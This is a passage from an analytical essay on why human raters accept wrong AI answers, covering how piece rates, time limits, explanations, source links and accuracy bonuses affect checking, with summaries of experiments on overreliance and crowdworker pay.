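When the queue is empty, checking no longer reduces the rater's earnings, and under an hourly wage, unpaid waiting gives the rater a reason to spend longer on each task, as the right-hand column of the table shows. Paying for waiting time would remove this incentive. With the capped wage, the rater would again lose $1.75 by checking, because they could be paid to wait for those nine minutes instead. This doesn't justify unpaid waiting, which also leaves raters poorer and more anxious to finish whatever work appears.

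The effect reverses when workers compete for tasks. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, said that good work there goes quickly. Workers left their computers on overnight and started at three in the morning when well-paid tasks appeared. A rater who spends nine minutes on one answer there may lose the next three tasks to other people. The rater cannot make up the loss later, because once the available tasks are taken, there is more waiting.

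If a vendor assigns a rater 20 tasks for the week and nobody else can take them, a slow check only delays the next task. Two raters with the same wage and the same hours of unpaid waiting could therefore have opposite incentives, one to check carefully and the other to rush for shared tasks. If raters respond to these incentives, they should accept wrong answers less often in slack weeks with assigned tasks and more often when competing for shared ones. A fixed habit of deferring to machines would not produce that difference.

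### When a limit makes checking impossible

An employer could offset the costs described so far. If a check costs the rater $3.75, a large enough bonus for correct verdicts or penalty for missed errors would make checking worthwhile. But some time limits are too short for any useful check. In the checking rule, such a limit pushes the detection rate *d* towards zero, so a larger stake makes almost no difference.

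Suppose an answer makes ten factual claims, one of them false. Reading it takes three minutes, and looking up each claim takes two. With a strict limit of five minutes, the rater can look up only one claim and, choosing at random, has a 10 percent chance of finding the error. A limit of 13 minutes allows five claims and raises the chance to 50 percent, and checking all ten takes 23 minutes. A skilled rater will do better by checking the most doubtful claims first. But with a five-minute limit, even a rater who would lose the job over a single missed error doesn't have time to check all ten.

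Real tasks can come close to this. The NVIDIA tasks described earlier require reading about a thousand words, which takes four minutes at 250 words a minute. At that speed, a rater given three minutes would not finish reading, and one given five would have a minute left to check facts and write the justifications. The former Outlier worker described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback.

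Under such a time limit, raising the penalty for missed errors may lead raters to reject more correct answers. They cannot investigate, so they can protect themselves only by rejecting anything that looks doubtful, or by skipping it if the rules allow. They would also accept fewer wrong answers, and an employer who looked only at the wrong answers might believe that the penalty had made raters check.

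Whether a time limit discourages checking or prevents it also depends on the rater. A chemist may see at once that a reaction is impossible, while a generalist would need half an hour to find out. If both have five minutes and approve the answer, lack of time may fully explain the generalist's mistake but does little to explain the chemist's.

### Deadlines in experiments

Experiments can vary the time available while keeping the task the same. The studies below used puzzles, predictions and medical images, not ratings of language models' answers. Participants could also see most of what they needed on the screen, so extra time went to thinking rather than searching outside sources.

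In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying logical rules to their symptoms. Each case had a best medicine and a second-best one that earned half credit. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, the second-best 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent. They defined overreliance as the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people followed, so it covers more than following wrong advice.

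Some participants saw a timer that counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle, turned red at zero and then continued into negative numbers. They could still answer after that without a direct penalty. In the larger of the two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, each with timers on every puzzle or on none. The table shows the averages.

| Condition | Seconds per puzzle, no timer → timer | Accuracy score, no timer → timer | Overreliance, no timer → timer |
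|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 | – |
| Advice shown at the start | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 36% → 44% |

When the AI's advice came first, the timer raised overreliance by 18 percentage points, but the accuracy score barely changed and people worked almost twice as fast. At those averages, someone would earn roughly 12 points in 20 minutes without the timer and 22 with it. The timer also made the AI's recommendations more valuable relative to people's own judgement, because people working without AI did much worse under it, while the recommendations alone would have scored 0.70. Relying on the AI more was therefore reasonable for someone trying to treat as many patients as possible, though it would have been a bad response for an employer who mainly wanted to find the AI's mistakes.

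Participants could still check the puzzles under the timer. Those who saw the advice at the start took 41 seconds on average, less than the 60 the timer suggested. In an exploratory analysis by Swaroop and colleagues, the half of participants who overrelied most were 55 percent accurate on hard puzzles under time pressure when they saw the advice first, and 70 percent accurate when they had to answer before seeing it. Evidently they could do somewhat better in the time available, but did so only when they had to answer first.

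The smaller experiment, with 159 people, switched the timers on and off between five-minute blocks. Overreliance on advice shown at the start rose only from 51 to 56 percent, which could be chance. The small difference may partly be because people kept working fast after the timer disappeared. If only current time pressure mattered, they should have slowed down again. They may have learned an efficient method, or formed a habit that continued after it stopped being useful. In either case, raters may not return to careful checking immediately when a vendor relaxes its deadlines.

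Deadlines don't always make people more likely to follow an AI. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had to form a first answer from the time they had to weigh the AI's suggestion, using tasks that involved spatial reasoning and estimating counts. The effect of limiting time for the first answer depended on the task. People became more likely to follow the AI when they had more time to weigh its suggestion.

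This fits the other results if time pressure favours whichever answer takes the least work. When people see the advice first, they can finish quickly by accepting it. Once they have given their own answer, keeping it is quicker than reconsidering. Rating seems closer to the first situation, because the machine's answer is on the screen from the start and the rater has usually not worked out another. But Cao and colleagues measured how often people followed suggestions in general, so their result does not show how a longer second phase would affect the acceptance of wrong suggestions.

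Time pressure also affects experts. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts did this first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. A timer ran for half the images in each round. Time pressure made the experts rely more on the AI. It also appeared to weaken confirmation bias, which here meant a tendency to follow the AI more closely when its estimate matched their own earlier mistake. Rosbach and colleagues had expected the opposite. Perhaps the experts followed the AI more uniformly because they had less time to compare its estimate with their own impression. The finding is tentative, with only 28 participants, but it is evidence against the idea that time pressure makes every bias worse.

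### More time without lost earnings

In most jobs, a rater who takes longer gives up something else. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) removed that trade-off in *Deciding Fast and Slow*. They recruited 47 people on Mechanical Turk to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. Participants practised on 15 cases with feedback, then judged 36 more with an AI's prediction in view. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case and could not move on until the time ran out, so they could not earn more by hurrying.

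The researchers reversed the AI's prediction in eight cases where it had been right, so that participants would have a fair chance of noticing the mistake. Overreliance, the share of these false predictions that people accepted, fell from 52 percent with 10 seconds to 33 percent with 25. Extra time helped even though it came with no extra pay, which suggests that 10 seconds had been too short for some people to work out the answer. Each person saw only two false predictions at each time limit, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

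A second experiment, with 479 people, was less encouraging. Participants could see three facts about each student that the AI lacked. Rastogi and colleagues focused on cases where the AI was wrong and its confidence was low. People who worked alone, with 25 seconds per case, were right in 62 percent of these cases. People who had the same time but saw the AI's prediction were right in only 38 percent. A group with about 18 seconds for every case scored 36 percent, so the extra time alone made almost no difference.

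Two explanations other than bias could account for the 24-point gap between working alone and working with the AI. The gap looks like strong evidence of bias because both groups had the same time and neither could finish early, but waiting out the clock does not require thinking, so participants who saw a prediction could still save mental effort by accepting it. They had also heard that the AI was 85 percent accurate, when its accuracy in the test was about 60 percent. People working alone were right about 62 percent of the time overall, so anyone who believed the stated figure had good reason to follow the AI, even after careful thought.

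Another group received the same 25 seconds and also saw a label saying that the AI's confidence was low. Their accuracy on these cases rose to 44 percent. No group saw the label without the change in time, so the label's effect on its own is unknown. But adding it helped when the extra seconds alone had not, perhaps because it gave people a reason to doubt the prediction.

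## Experiments that make checking cheaper

Other experiments reduce the work of checking an AI's answer, usually by showing an explanation or a source beside it, instead of giving people more time to check. If people accept wrong answers to save effort, they should accept fewer when checking is easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this prediction with mazes, in five studies with 731 people.

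### The maze task

Each maze had a starting point and four possible exits, and participants had to find the exit that the start led to. A simulated AI suggested one, and the researchers set 80 percent of its suggestions to be right. People working alone in pilot studies had done about as well, at 83.5 percent. Participants practised with feedback, then did the test mazes without it. Nobody told them how accurate the AI was. Someone choosing exits at random would still accept 25 percent of the wrong suggestions.

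The mazes were grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Six people had tried them beforehand without help. The researchers kept a small maze only if all six solved it, and a medium or large one only if at least one person failed.

Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw an explanation, either a path drawn on the maze or a written list of moves ("left, up, right"). If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. People could therefore check a suggestion by following the path to see whether it crossed a wall, without solving the maze themselves.

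In the first three studies, participants earned a flat $4 for about 20 minutes. They earned nothing extra for correct answers, and taking longer to check lowered their hourly earnings, much as it would under a piece rate. Those who checked anyway must have had other reasons. A few said they enjoyed the mazes, and some may have wanted to protect their approval rating on the recruitment platform.

### Harder mazes and harder explanations

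The first study had 340 participants. Half did small and medium mazes, and half did large ones. Within each half, one group saw the drawn path and the other saw only the suggestion. Without the path, people overrelied on the suggestion more in medium mazes than in small ones. In large mazes, the path reduced overreliance and also seemed to improve accuracy. In small mazes it made no visible difference, as the researchers had predicted, because solving a small maze is about as quick as following a path drawn through it.

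Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted a reduction on medium mazes, but the results did not confirm it. The estimate was in the predicted direction but too uncertain to rule out zero. They suggest that these mazes were not hard enough for the path to save much work.

The estimates are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points. The path's effect was 0.9 on medium mazes (plausible range −0.3 to 2.1) and 1.7 on large ones (0.9 to 2.8). These ranges overlap too much to establish that the path helped more on large mazes than on medium ones. For small mazes the range is −1.7 to 2.2, so a sizeable effect in either direction is possible. The study is good evidence that a drawn path helps with large mazes, but weaker evidence that the benefit depends on difficulty.

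For the second study, the researchers recruited another 170 people, gave them the written moves, and compared them with the 170 who had already seen the drawn path. People who saw the written moves overrelied on the AI more, in both medium and large mazes. In an exploratory analysis, they did about the same as people who saw no explanation. That counts against the bias view's claim that the mere presence of an explanation raises trust, since the written moves should then have led people to accept more wrong suggestions. But the researchers recruited the written-move and drawn-path groups separately, so differences between the people in them may have contributed to the gap in overreliance.

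The third study tested how low overreliance could go on large mazes. Sixteen new participants saw a path that stopped where the AI had crossed a wall. They overrelied less than participants who saw no explanation, but not clearly less than those who saw the ordinary path. Another 15 saw a path that turned blue after the crossing, and they accepted none of the wrong suggestions.

The 0 percent result comes from only 15 people, each of whom saw just three wrong suggestions. If one person in ten were prone to accepting such errors, a random group of 15 would include no such person about a fifth of the time. Participants may also have learned in the practice rounds that the blue line meant "wrong", and then rejected those suggestions without looking at the maze. The result is evidence only against the crudest form of deference, in which people follow a machine they know is wrong.

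### A bonus for accuracy and a price for help

In the fourth study, 114 people did large mazes, half of them with the drawn path. Everyone earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. The larger bonus reduced overreliance. The drawn path reduced it too, as in the first study.

The direction of the bonus effect fits the checking rule. The AI was wrong about a fifth of the time, so a check that always found the error would earn a fifth of the bonus on average. That is 0.2 cents at the low rate and 10 cents at the high one. At the studies' basic pay of $12 an hour, a rater earns 10 cents in half a minute and 0.2 cents in less than a second.

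The design may have exaggerated the effect, because participants experienced both payment rates and could compare them. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose it so that participants could compare the rates, since people tend to judge a payment against a reference point. A rater who has known only one rate might respond less to its size.

The fifth study used a method from research on mental effort to measure how much pay people would give up for an easier check. Each of the 76 participants chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing one that also came with an explanation for 50. Choosing the explanation lowered the next offer for it to 25 credits, and refusing it raised the offer to 75. After five such choices, the offer was close to the amount that made the two options equally attractive.

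People gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn path on medium mazes than on small ones. On medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits for a drawn path than for written moves. One hundred credits were worth 10 cents on those mazes, so those 19 credits were worth about 2 cents, or six seconds of work at $12 an hour.

Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret these sums as the value people put on saving effort. But participants earned credits only for correct answers, so a path that improved their accuracy was worth paying for even if they didn't mind the effort. Suppose someone would be right 80 percent of the time without the path and 95 percent with it. A reward of 100 credits without the path and one of 84 credits with it would both earn them about 80 credits on average, so they would give up about 16 credits for the accuracy alone. The study shows that people recognise useful help and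 will pay for it, but it doesn't isolate how much of the price reflects effort.

### Unwilling to check, or unable

A drawn path changes two terms of the checking rule. It reduces the effort of verification, because following a line is quicker than searching a large maze. It also raises the detection rate, because anyone who follows the line as far as the wall can see the error. Without the path, someone who tries hard may still get lost and accept the AI's exit.

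A higher detection rate can reduce overreliance even if nobody becomes more willing to check. Suppose half the participants always check and the other half never do. Those who check find 60 percent of errors when they have to solve the maze, and 95 percent when they can follow a path. Overreliance then falls from 70 to 52.5 percent, although the same people are checking. Without the path, some of the accepted errors came from people who had checked the answer and missed the mistake.

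The bonus study better separates unwillingness to check from inability. A larger bonus can't make a maze easier, so people who overrelied less when they could earn 50 cents instead of 1 cent must have worked harder. At least some of the overreliance at 1 cent therefore came from unwillingness. We still don't know how much of the drawn path's effect did too.

To find out, researchers would have to observe the checking itself. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of how people handle false answers from AI systems. Nearly all the studies measured whether people relied on a wrong answer, but few measured whether they doubted it or tried to verify it. The paper also distinguishes attempting a check from completing one successfully. The maze studies measured only the final choice, so a failed attempt looks the same as no attempt.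 Requiring some participants to trace the path before answering would help separate the two, because most of their remaining errors would come from being unable to trace it correctly.

### When the explanation doesn't contain the error

In the maze task, the path shown as an explanation crossed a wall only if it led to a wrong exit, and every path to a wrong exit crossed one, so anyone who followed the whole path could tell whether the exit was right. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real AI systems don't provide explanations this reliable, and they did not test less reliable ones.

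A language model's explanation of a wrong answer may show the mistake, but it may also skip over it or support it with an invented fact. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and its explanations reveal the error in 8 of the 20 wrong ones. A rater who reads every explanation carefully still accepts the other 12, which is an over-acceptance rate of 60 percent. Of the 92 answers the rater accepts, 13 percent are wrong. A rater used to explanations that always reveal the error might think almost none of them were wrong, and see no reason to consult another source.

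Before turning to mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran two studies with a task closer to rating. Participants answered questions about Wikipedia passages of one or five paragraphs, and the explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the text. The researchers stopped both studies early because the effect did not seem large, and they did not report the figures. They think the task was too easy. In one study, at least 7 of the 17 people given the longer passage without highlights said they skimmed or searched it. An easy task would fit their theory, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results. The theory's main experimental support therefore comes from a task chosen because it allowed large differences in effort, and raters may spend much of their time on work more like the Wikipedia task.

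### Long searches and close calls

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found almost the opposite pattern in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, where explanations helped with easy decisions but not hard ones.

In the experiment, 200 people read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. They classified some biographies alone, then others with an AI's suggestion. For 97 participants, the screen also highlighted the words that had counted most for and against the AI's choice. The AI was right in about 74 percent of cases. The analysis covered 14 biographies that the AI got wrong. Each participant saw five of these with the AI's suggestion and nine without it.

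Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they worked alone. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular profession, the difficulty score is

1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8.

The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. A biography scores 0.2 if 84 percent agree and 0.6 if 52 percent agree.

People accepted far more wrong suggestions from the AI as the biographies got harder. The highlighted words helped people accept fewer of them on easy biographies, but helped less as difficulty rose. They didn't help on the hardest biographies, where people who saw highlights may even have agreed with the AI slightly more often.

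The two teams mean different things by difficulty. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but it has one clear solution. The biographies all took about the same effort to read, but the hard ones were still ambiguous afterwards. A hard one might describe someone who lectures at a university and also treats patients. Maze size mainly increases the effort of checking, whereas ambiguity makes checking less likely to catch an error. Highlighting the word "university" shows why the AI chose "professor", but not whether the person is one.

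The evidence for this pattern is fairly weak. It comes from 14 biographies, and the change in the highlights' effect was statistically significant for agreement with the AI but not for accuracy.

Another result is harder for the effort view to explain. Even on easy biographies, with or without highlights, people chose the AI's wrong answer more often when they saw it than when they worked alone. Reading a short biography takes little effort, but a correct answer earned only one penny. Participants made 30 decisions in about 16 minutes, so accepting a suggestion without reading the biography could save perhaps half a minute. The result may reflect either deference to the AI or a choice to save a little effort because the reward for a correct answer was even smaller.

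### What an explanation lets people verify

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) proposes a principle that can reconcile the two sets of results. They argue, as Zhang and colleagues summarise it, that explanations improve people's reliance on an AI only if they let people verify whether the AI is correct.

A path drawn on a maze lets people check the answer even if they have no idea which exit is right. Written moves also make checking possible, but following them takes so much work that they offer little advantage over solving the maze. Highlighted words let readers check a biography only if they already know enough to judge it, and those readers needed the least help. To be useful, an explanation therefore has to contain enough to settle the question and take clearly less effort to use than working out the answer. By this standard, a rater checking a date would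 benefit from a link to the right paragraph of a reliable source. A generalist judging a chemistry answer would gain much less from another page of chemistry by the same model.

The principle becomes circular if researchers decide whether an explanation allowed verification only after seeing whether it worked. To avoid this, they could first ask a separate group to check answers as carefully as possible using the explanation, and record the share of errors the group finds. They could then compare that rate with the rate among people who are free to choose whether to check.

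Another experiment compared explanations that left readers different amounts of work. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) describe delays that force people to think as one form of "cognitive forcing". An incomplete explanation might work the same way, because readers have to fill in the rest.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong et al., 2025) reports two studies of how explanations affect overreliance on AI suggestions. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. The AI's suggestions came with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. In both studies, partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more.

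The effort view predicts this ranking, since a full explanation leaves less work for the person checking. If the main problem were that full explanations let people agree without thinking, the partial ones should have done better. But a full explanation also contains more information, so it probably raised the detection rate as well as reducing effort, as in the mazes. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited more from the explanations, which suggests that even these took some effort to use. Vasconcelos and colleagues had looked for the same link on large mazes and found none.

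### Sources beside a language model's answer

For a factual answer, the closest equivalent of a drawn path is a link to a source that confirms or contradicts it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested such links with 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Each person answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, after seeing each one answered by a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but participants did not know this.

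The answers came with or without a paragraph of explanation, and with or without three links. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong and asked participants not to search the web, so the links were the main way to check. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
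|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Links alone reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points and increased acceptance of right ones by 6. People became better at telling the two apart, which general suspicion of the model would not have achieved. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. When shown an explanation with the links, people accepted wrong answers almost as often as when Theta gave only its answer.

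Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened at least one every time they could. People spent about two minutes on a question when they opened a link and one minute when they didn't. They received a flat $3.75, or about 25 cents a minute, and nothing for accuracy, so opening a link took roughly 25 cents' worth of their time for no financial return. The effort view would predict a low rate of checking under these conditions.

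In an earlier part of the research, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to describe their thoughts aloud while using ChatGPT. They report a source-clicking rate of 64 percent, compared with 26 percent in the online experiment. The tasks differed, and the researchers caution that thinking aloud can change how people behave. Still, the gap suggests that many people who leave links unopened would open them if they had a reason to, such as a researcher listening.

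When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link still accepted its answer 63 percent of the time, even though the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate. They gave the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who had links and ignored them. This gap may overstate the benefit of clicking, because people chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful or already doubtful.

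A link makes it easy to start checking an answer, but the reader still has to find the right sentence on the page and compare it with the answer. Some people who clicked probably gave up or misread what they found. A researcher who counted clicks as checks would conclude that these people had checked the answer and accepted it out of bias towards the model.

Three of the 12 explanations Theta wrote for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted wrong answers 70 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 percent of the time when it was consistent.

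Kim and colleagues expected most people to be able to notice the contradictions, because the explanations were short and required no special knowledge. Noticing them didn't require a source either, so the 70 percent is a sign that many participants weren't reading closely. Nobody followed the blue path, and the difference may be that the blue line marked the mistake, whereas Theta's readers had to put two statements together to see it. But there were only three contradictory explanations, so something else about those questions could account for part of the result.

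### Quotations, passages and imperfect sources

If the right sentence is hard to find, a tool could show it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three ways of helping people verify AI-generated answers against a document: giving them the full PDF, passages that a search program had picked out of it, or an explanation written by a language model. The passages and the explanations both made checking faster than the PDF alone, and people stayed confident in their verdicts. But the explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers and miss more of the wrong ones. The study suggests that people may check complex answers more accurately with the whole document.

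Speed is therefore a poor measure of whether a tool has made checking easier. People may finish sooner because the evidence is easier to find, or because they have stopped looking for it. Blanchard and colleagues similarly distinguish sources, which reduce the effort of verification, from explanations, which may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29. One said they would probably not check a source if they were in a rush, because of the extra work. Participants said they liked excerpts from the source because these showed which part supported the answer and took less effort to check than a link.

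In the same project, about 95 percent of 1,000 surveyed users said they verified chatbot answers at least some of the time, but only 14 said they always did. On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that fact-checking takes too much time. Users could give these responses and still do very little checking on any particular occasion. The project's main experiment, with 5,151 people, tested labels for confidence and sources. It measured what participants thought of an answer, not whether they accepted it, so it can't show whether the quotations people prefer would make them accept wrong answers less often.

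One interviewee saw no need to check answers labeled high-confidence, taking the label to mean that the AI had already checked them. Unopened links can have a similar effect, since several of Kim's participants said that the presence of sources made an answer more credible. This did no visible harm in that experiment, where the sources were good. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants who ignored the links were correct 24 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for those who had no links.

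Sources in products that people use are less dependable. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search tool, ran 2,000 of the tool's claims through two automatic checkers. Both checkers found that 8.7 percent of the claims had no support in the evidence attached to them, and at least one checker found this for 31.1 percent. The checkers often disagreed, so the true rate is uncertain. A rater who opens such a source can discover that it doesn't support the claim, but one who only sees that a source is there may be more confident in the claim than if it had none.

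Improving the models alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measured how well justifications from seven models helped raters judge whether an answer was correct. Larger models and further training greatly improved accuracy, but the justifications became no more useful to raters and sometimes less, especially when the answer was wrong. Supplying relevant information from outside the model helped, but rewording the justifications or adding suitably cautious language did not. Most of these measurements used a language model in place of a human rater, supported by a small study with people.

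If the pattern holds for human raters, errors won't get easier to find as they become rarer. To keep raters checking as often as before, an employer would then need to supply better evidence with each answer or pay them more for the errors they find.

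## Experiments that change what people are paid for

An employer can pay raters for the errors they find only if it knows which answers are wrong, but finished ratings are much easier to count. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs of this kind in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). As Holstein and colleagues summarise the argument, people whose pay depends on one part of a job may do that part better at the expense of the rest.

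### Paying for what is easy to count

In the earlier example, a rater earns $1 for skimming an answer in three minutes, or $20 an hour. Spending nine more minutes on a check means giving up $3, however much the vendor stresses accuracy.

In Holmström and Milgrom's analysis, an employer that cannot measure one part of a job may do better to weaken the reward for the part it can measure. A vendor could pay $15 an hour plus 25 cents per rating. A rater who skimmed would still earn $20 an hour, but each check would cost the rater only 75 cents in lost pay. The vendor would not have to measure accuracy, but raters would need some other reason to check, such as pride in their work. Ratings would also become more expensive, because a rater who checked everything would finish five an hour for $16.25, or $3.25 each.

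Measuring accuracy doesn't remove the problem, because any measure covers only some kinds of error. If auditors check names and dates but not the reasoning, raters who want to pass the audit have a reason to do the same.

### Higher pay for the same task

Mason and Watts (2009) tested whether higher pay improves work on Mechanical Turk. In one task, people put shuffled traffic-camera pictures, taken two seconds apart, back in order. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette, which reported a talk by Watts, the researchers assigned each person to one of three pay levels. The more people were paid, the more work they did, but their accuracy did not measurably improve. Mason and Watts attribute this to anchoring. People who earned more also thought the work was worth more, so the higher rate did not motivate them more.

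The effort view predicts much the same result for raters on a piece rate. Doubling the rate from $1 to $2 also doubles the pay a rater gives up by spending nine minutes on a check, from $3 to $6. The higher rate encourages checking only if it makes raters lose more when the employer catches a mistake.

In Mason and Watts's experiments, the form of pay mattered more than the amount. A quota, which pays for reaching a set target, produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate. A vendor can't simply copy this, because a quota of finished ratings would still reward speed. A quota of errors found would reward checking, but a rater whose queue contained few errors couldn't meet it.

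Nesta, a British innovation foundation, describes a similar experiment on labelling information during disasters. Higher pay did not always lead to more or better work, and sometimes lowered accuracy. The researchers had trouble recruiting enough people, so the evidence is weaker.

### When a bonus for accuracy works

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, tied a bonus to accuracy. They asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread articles of 500 to 700 words, each with 20 inserted typos. Everyone received 50 cents in base pay, and some workers could earn another $1 by finding at least 75 percent of the typos that other workers found. Workers offered the bonus found an average of 1.3 more typos than those who weren't, which raised the detection rate by 6.5 percentage points.

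Another group received the extra $1 regardless of how many typos they found, and they also found 1.3 more. Each additional typo cost about 36 cents with the accuracy bonus and 77 cents with the unconditional payment, because only about half the workers earned the bonus.

The unconditional payment probably helped because workers were afraid of rejection. Employers on Mechanical Turk can reject work, which leaves the worker unpaid and with a lower approval rating. When the researchers guaranteed the base pay to anyone who found a single typo, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer. Ho and colleagues therefore model a worker who chooses the quality of work *q* to maximise

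base pay × Pr(accepted | *q*) + bonus × Pr(bonus | *q*) − *c*(*q*),

where *c*(*q*) is the cost of producing that quality and both probabilities are the worker's own beliefs. Higher base pay makes acceptance more valuable, so a worker who is unsure of the standard may aim higher to be safe. A guarantee removes that reason. This may also explain why Mason and Watts saw no improvement. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers in earlier studies either had easy tasks or had received instructions that may have shaped their idea of how much was enough.

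By this reasoning, the vague standards that raters described in the union survey could make some of them more careful, but raters who think their employer cares mostly about speed would hurry.

The size and terms of the bonus mattered too. A 5-cent bonus had little or no effect, while each extra dollar led workers to find about 1.4 more typos. Making the bonus depend on finding 100 percent of what others found produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up. Workers who had to find 25 percent found 1.9 more typos than workers who had to find five, although five was 25 percent of the 20 typos. Those with the percentage target did not know how many typos there were, so they may have kept looking to be sure of the bonus.

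The researchers then tried the $1 bonus on other tasks. In one, workers decided whether pairs of pictures were identical. In the others, they transcribed handwriting or short recordings of people with heavy accents.

| Task | Did people who spent longer do better? | Effect of the accuracy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Yes, by 0.42 typos per minute | 1.3 more typos found |
| Comparing pictures | Yes, by 0.17 correct answers per minute | More correct answers |
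| Transcribing handwriting | No clear link | No clear effect |
| Transcribing accented speech | No clear link | No clear effect |

Workers without a bonus already transcribed 95 percent of the handwritten words correctly, so they had little room to improve. They got only 75 percent of the spoken words right, but trying harder apparently didn't help them understand the accents. Ho and colleagues conclude that accuracy bonuses work on "effort-responsive" tasks, where more effort produces better work. Under the checking rule, this means a bonus can improve accuracy only if the detection rate rises with effort.

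Rating includes both kinds of task. Looking up a date resembles proofreading, because most people will find the mistake if they spend long enough. A generalist judging an advanced chemistry answer may be more like the worker who cannot make out the accent. If a bonus fails to improve that rater's accuracy, the cause could be lack of knowledge rather than bias towards the machine.

Ho and colleagues recommend that employers run a small trial with fixed pay and compare time spent with quality of work. This comparison could mislead employers of raters. Conscientious people may work both more slowly and better, which would make quality seem to depend on effort more than it does. If raters spend longest on the hardest answers, extra time may go with more mistakes even when the extra time helps.

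All these bonuses required the researchers to know or estimate the right answer. An employer without an answer key can instead reward raters for agreeing with each other. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, compared social and financial incentives on Mechanical Turk and found that workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting what others would answer. This could backfire when most raters overlook the same error. If 60 percent of them approve a polished wrong answer, a rater who knows it is wrong is still more likely to earn the bonus by approving it.

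### Paying people to solve the problem themselves

Holstein and colleagues derived a bonus that rewards people for working without the AI and getting the answer right. They tested two versions on 180 people, with 60 in each of three pay schemes. Participants had five minutes to identify what was in up to 30 distorted photographs, choosing from 16 categories. For each photograph they saw the AI's suggestion, its confidence and any bonus on offer. They could accept the suggestion or open a second screen, which no longer showed it, and choose a category themselves.

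| Pay scheme | For any correct answer | Extra for a correct answer chosen on the second screen |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6p | Nothing |
| Flat bonus | 3p | 3p on every image |
| Targeted bonus | 3p | 6p on the 15 images where the AI's confidence was below 50% |

Participants could earn up to £1.80 in each scheme, plus £1 for taking part. To set the amounts, the researchers assumed that solving an image took 20 seconds, so someone who solved each image themselves would finish only 15. They also assumed that people and the AI would each be right half the time. Under the baseline scheme, someone who accepted every AI answer would then earn 90p, and someone who solved each image themselves would earn 45p. With the flat bonus, both would earn 45p.

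The researchers used earlier data on people's answers and the AI's predictions to choose three sets of ten images. People and the AI did about equally well on one set, the AI did better on another, and people did better on the third.

| Result | Baseline | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy on all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
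| Accuracy where both did equally well | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| Accuracy where the AI did better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Accuracy where people did better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images finished, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The first row includes both correct and wrong suggestions, so it measures how often people let the AI decide, not how often they overrelied on it.

Both bonuses sharply reduced that share. Under the targeted bonus, people accepted 10 percent of suggestions when a bonus was available and 45 percent when it wasn't.

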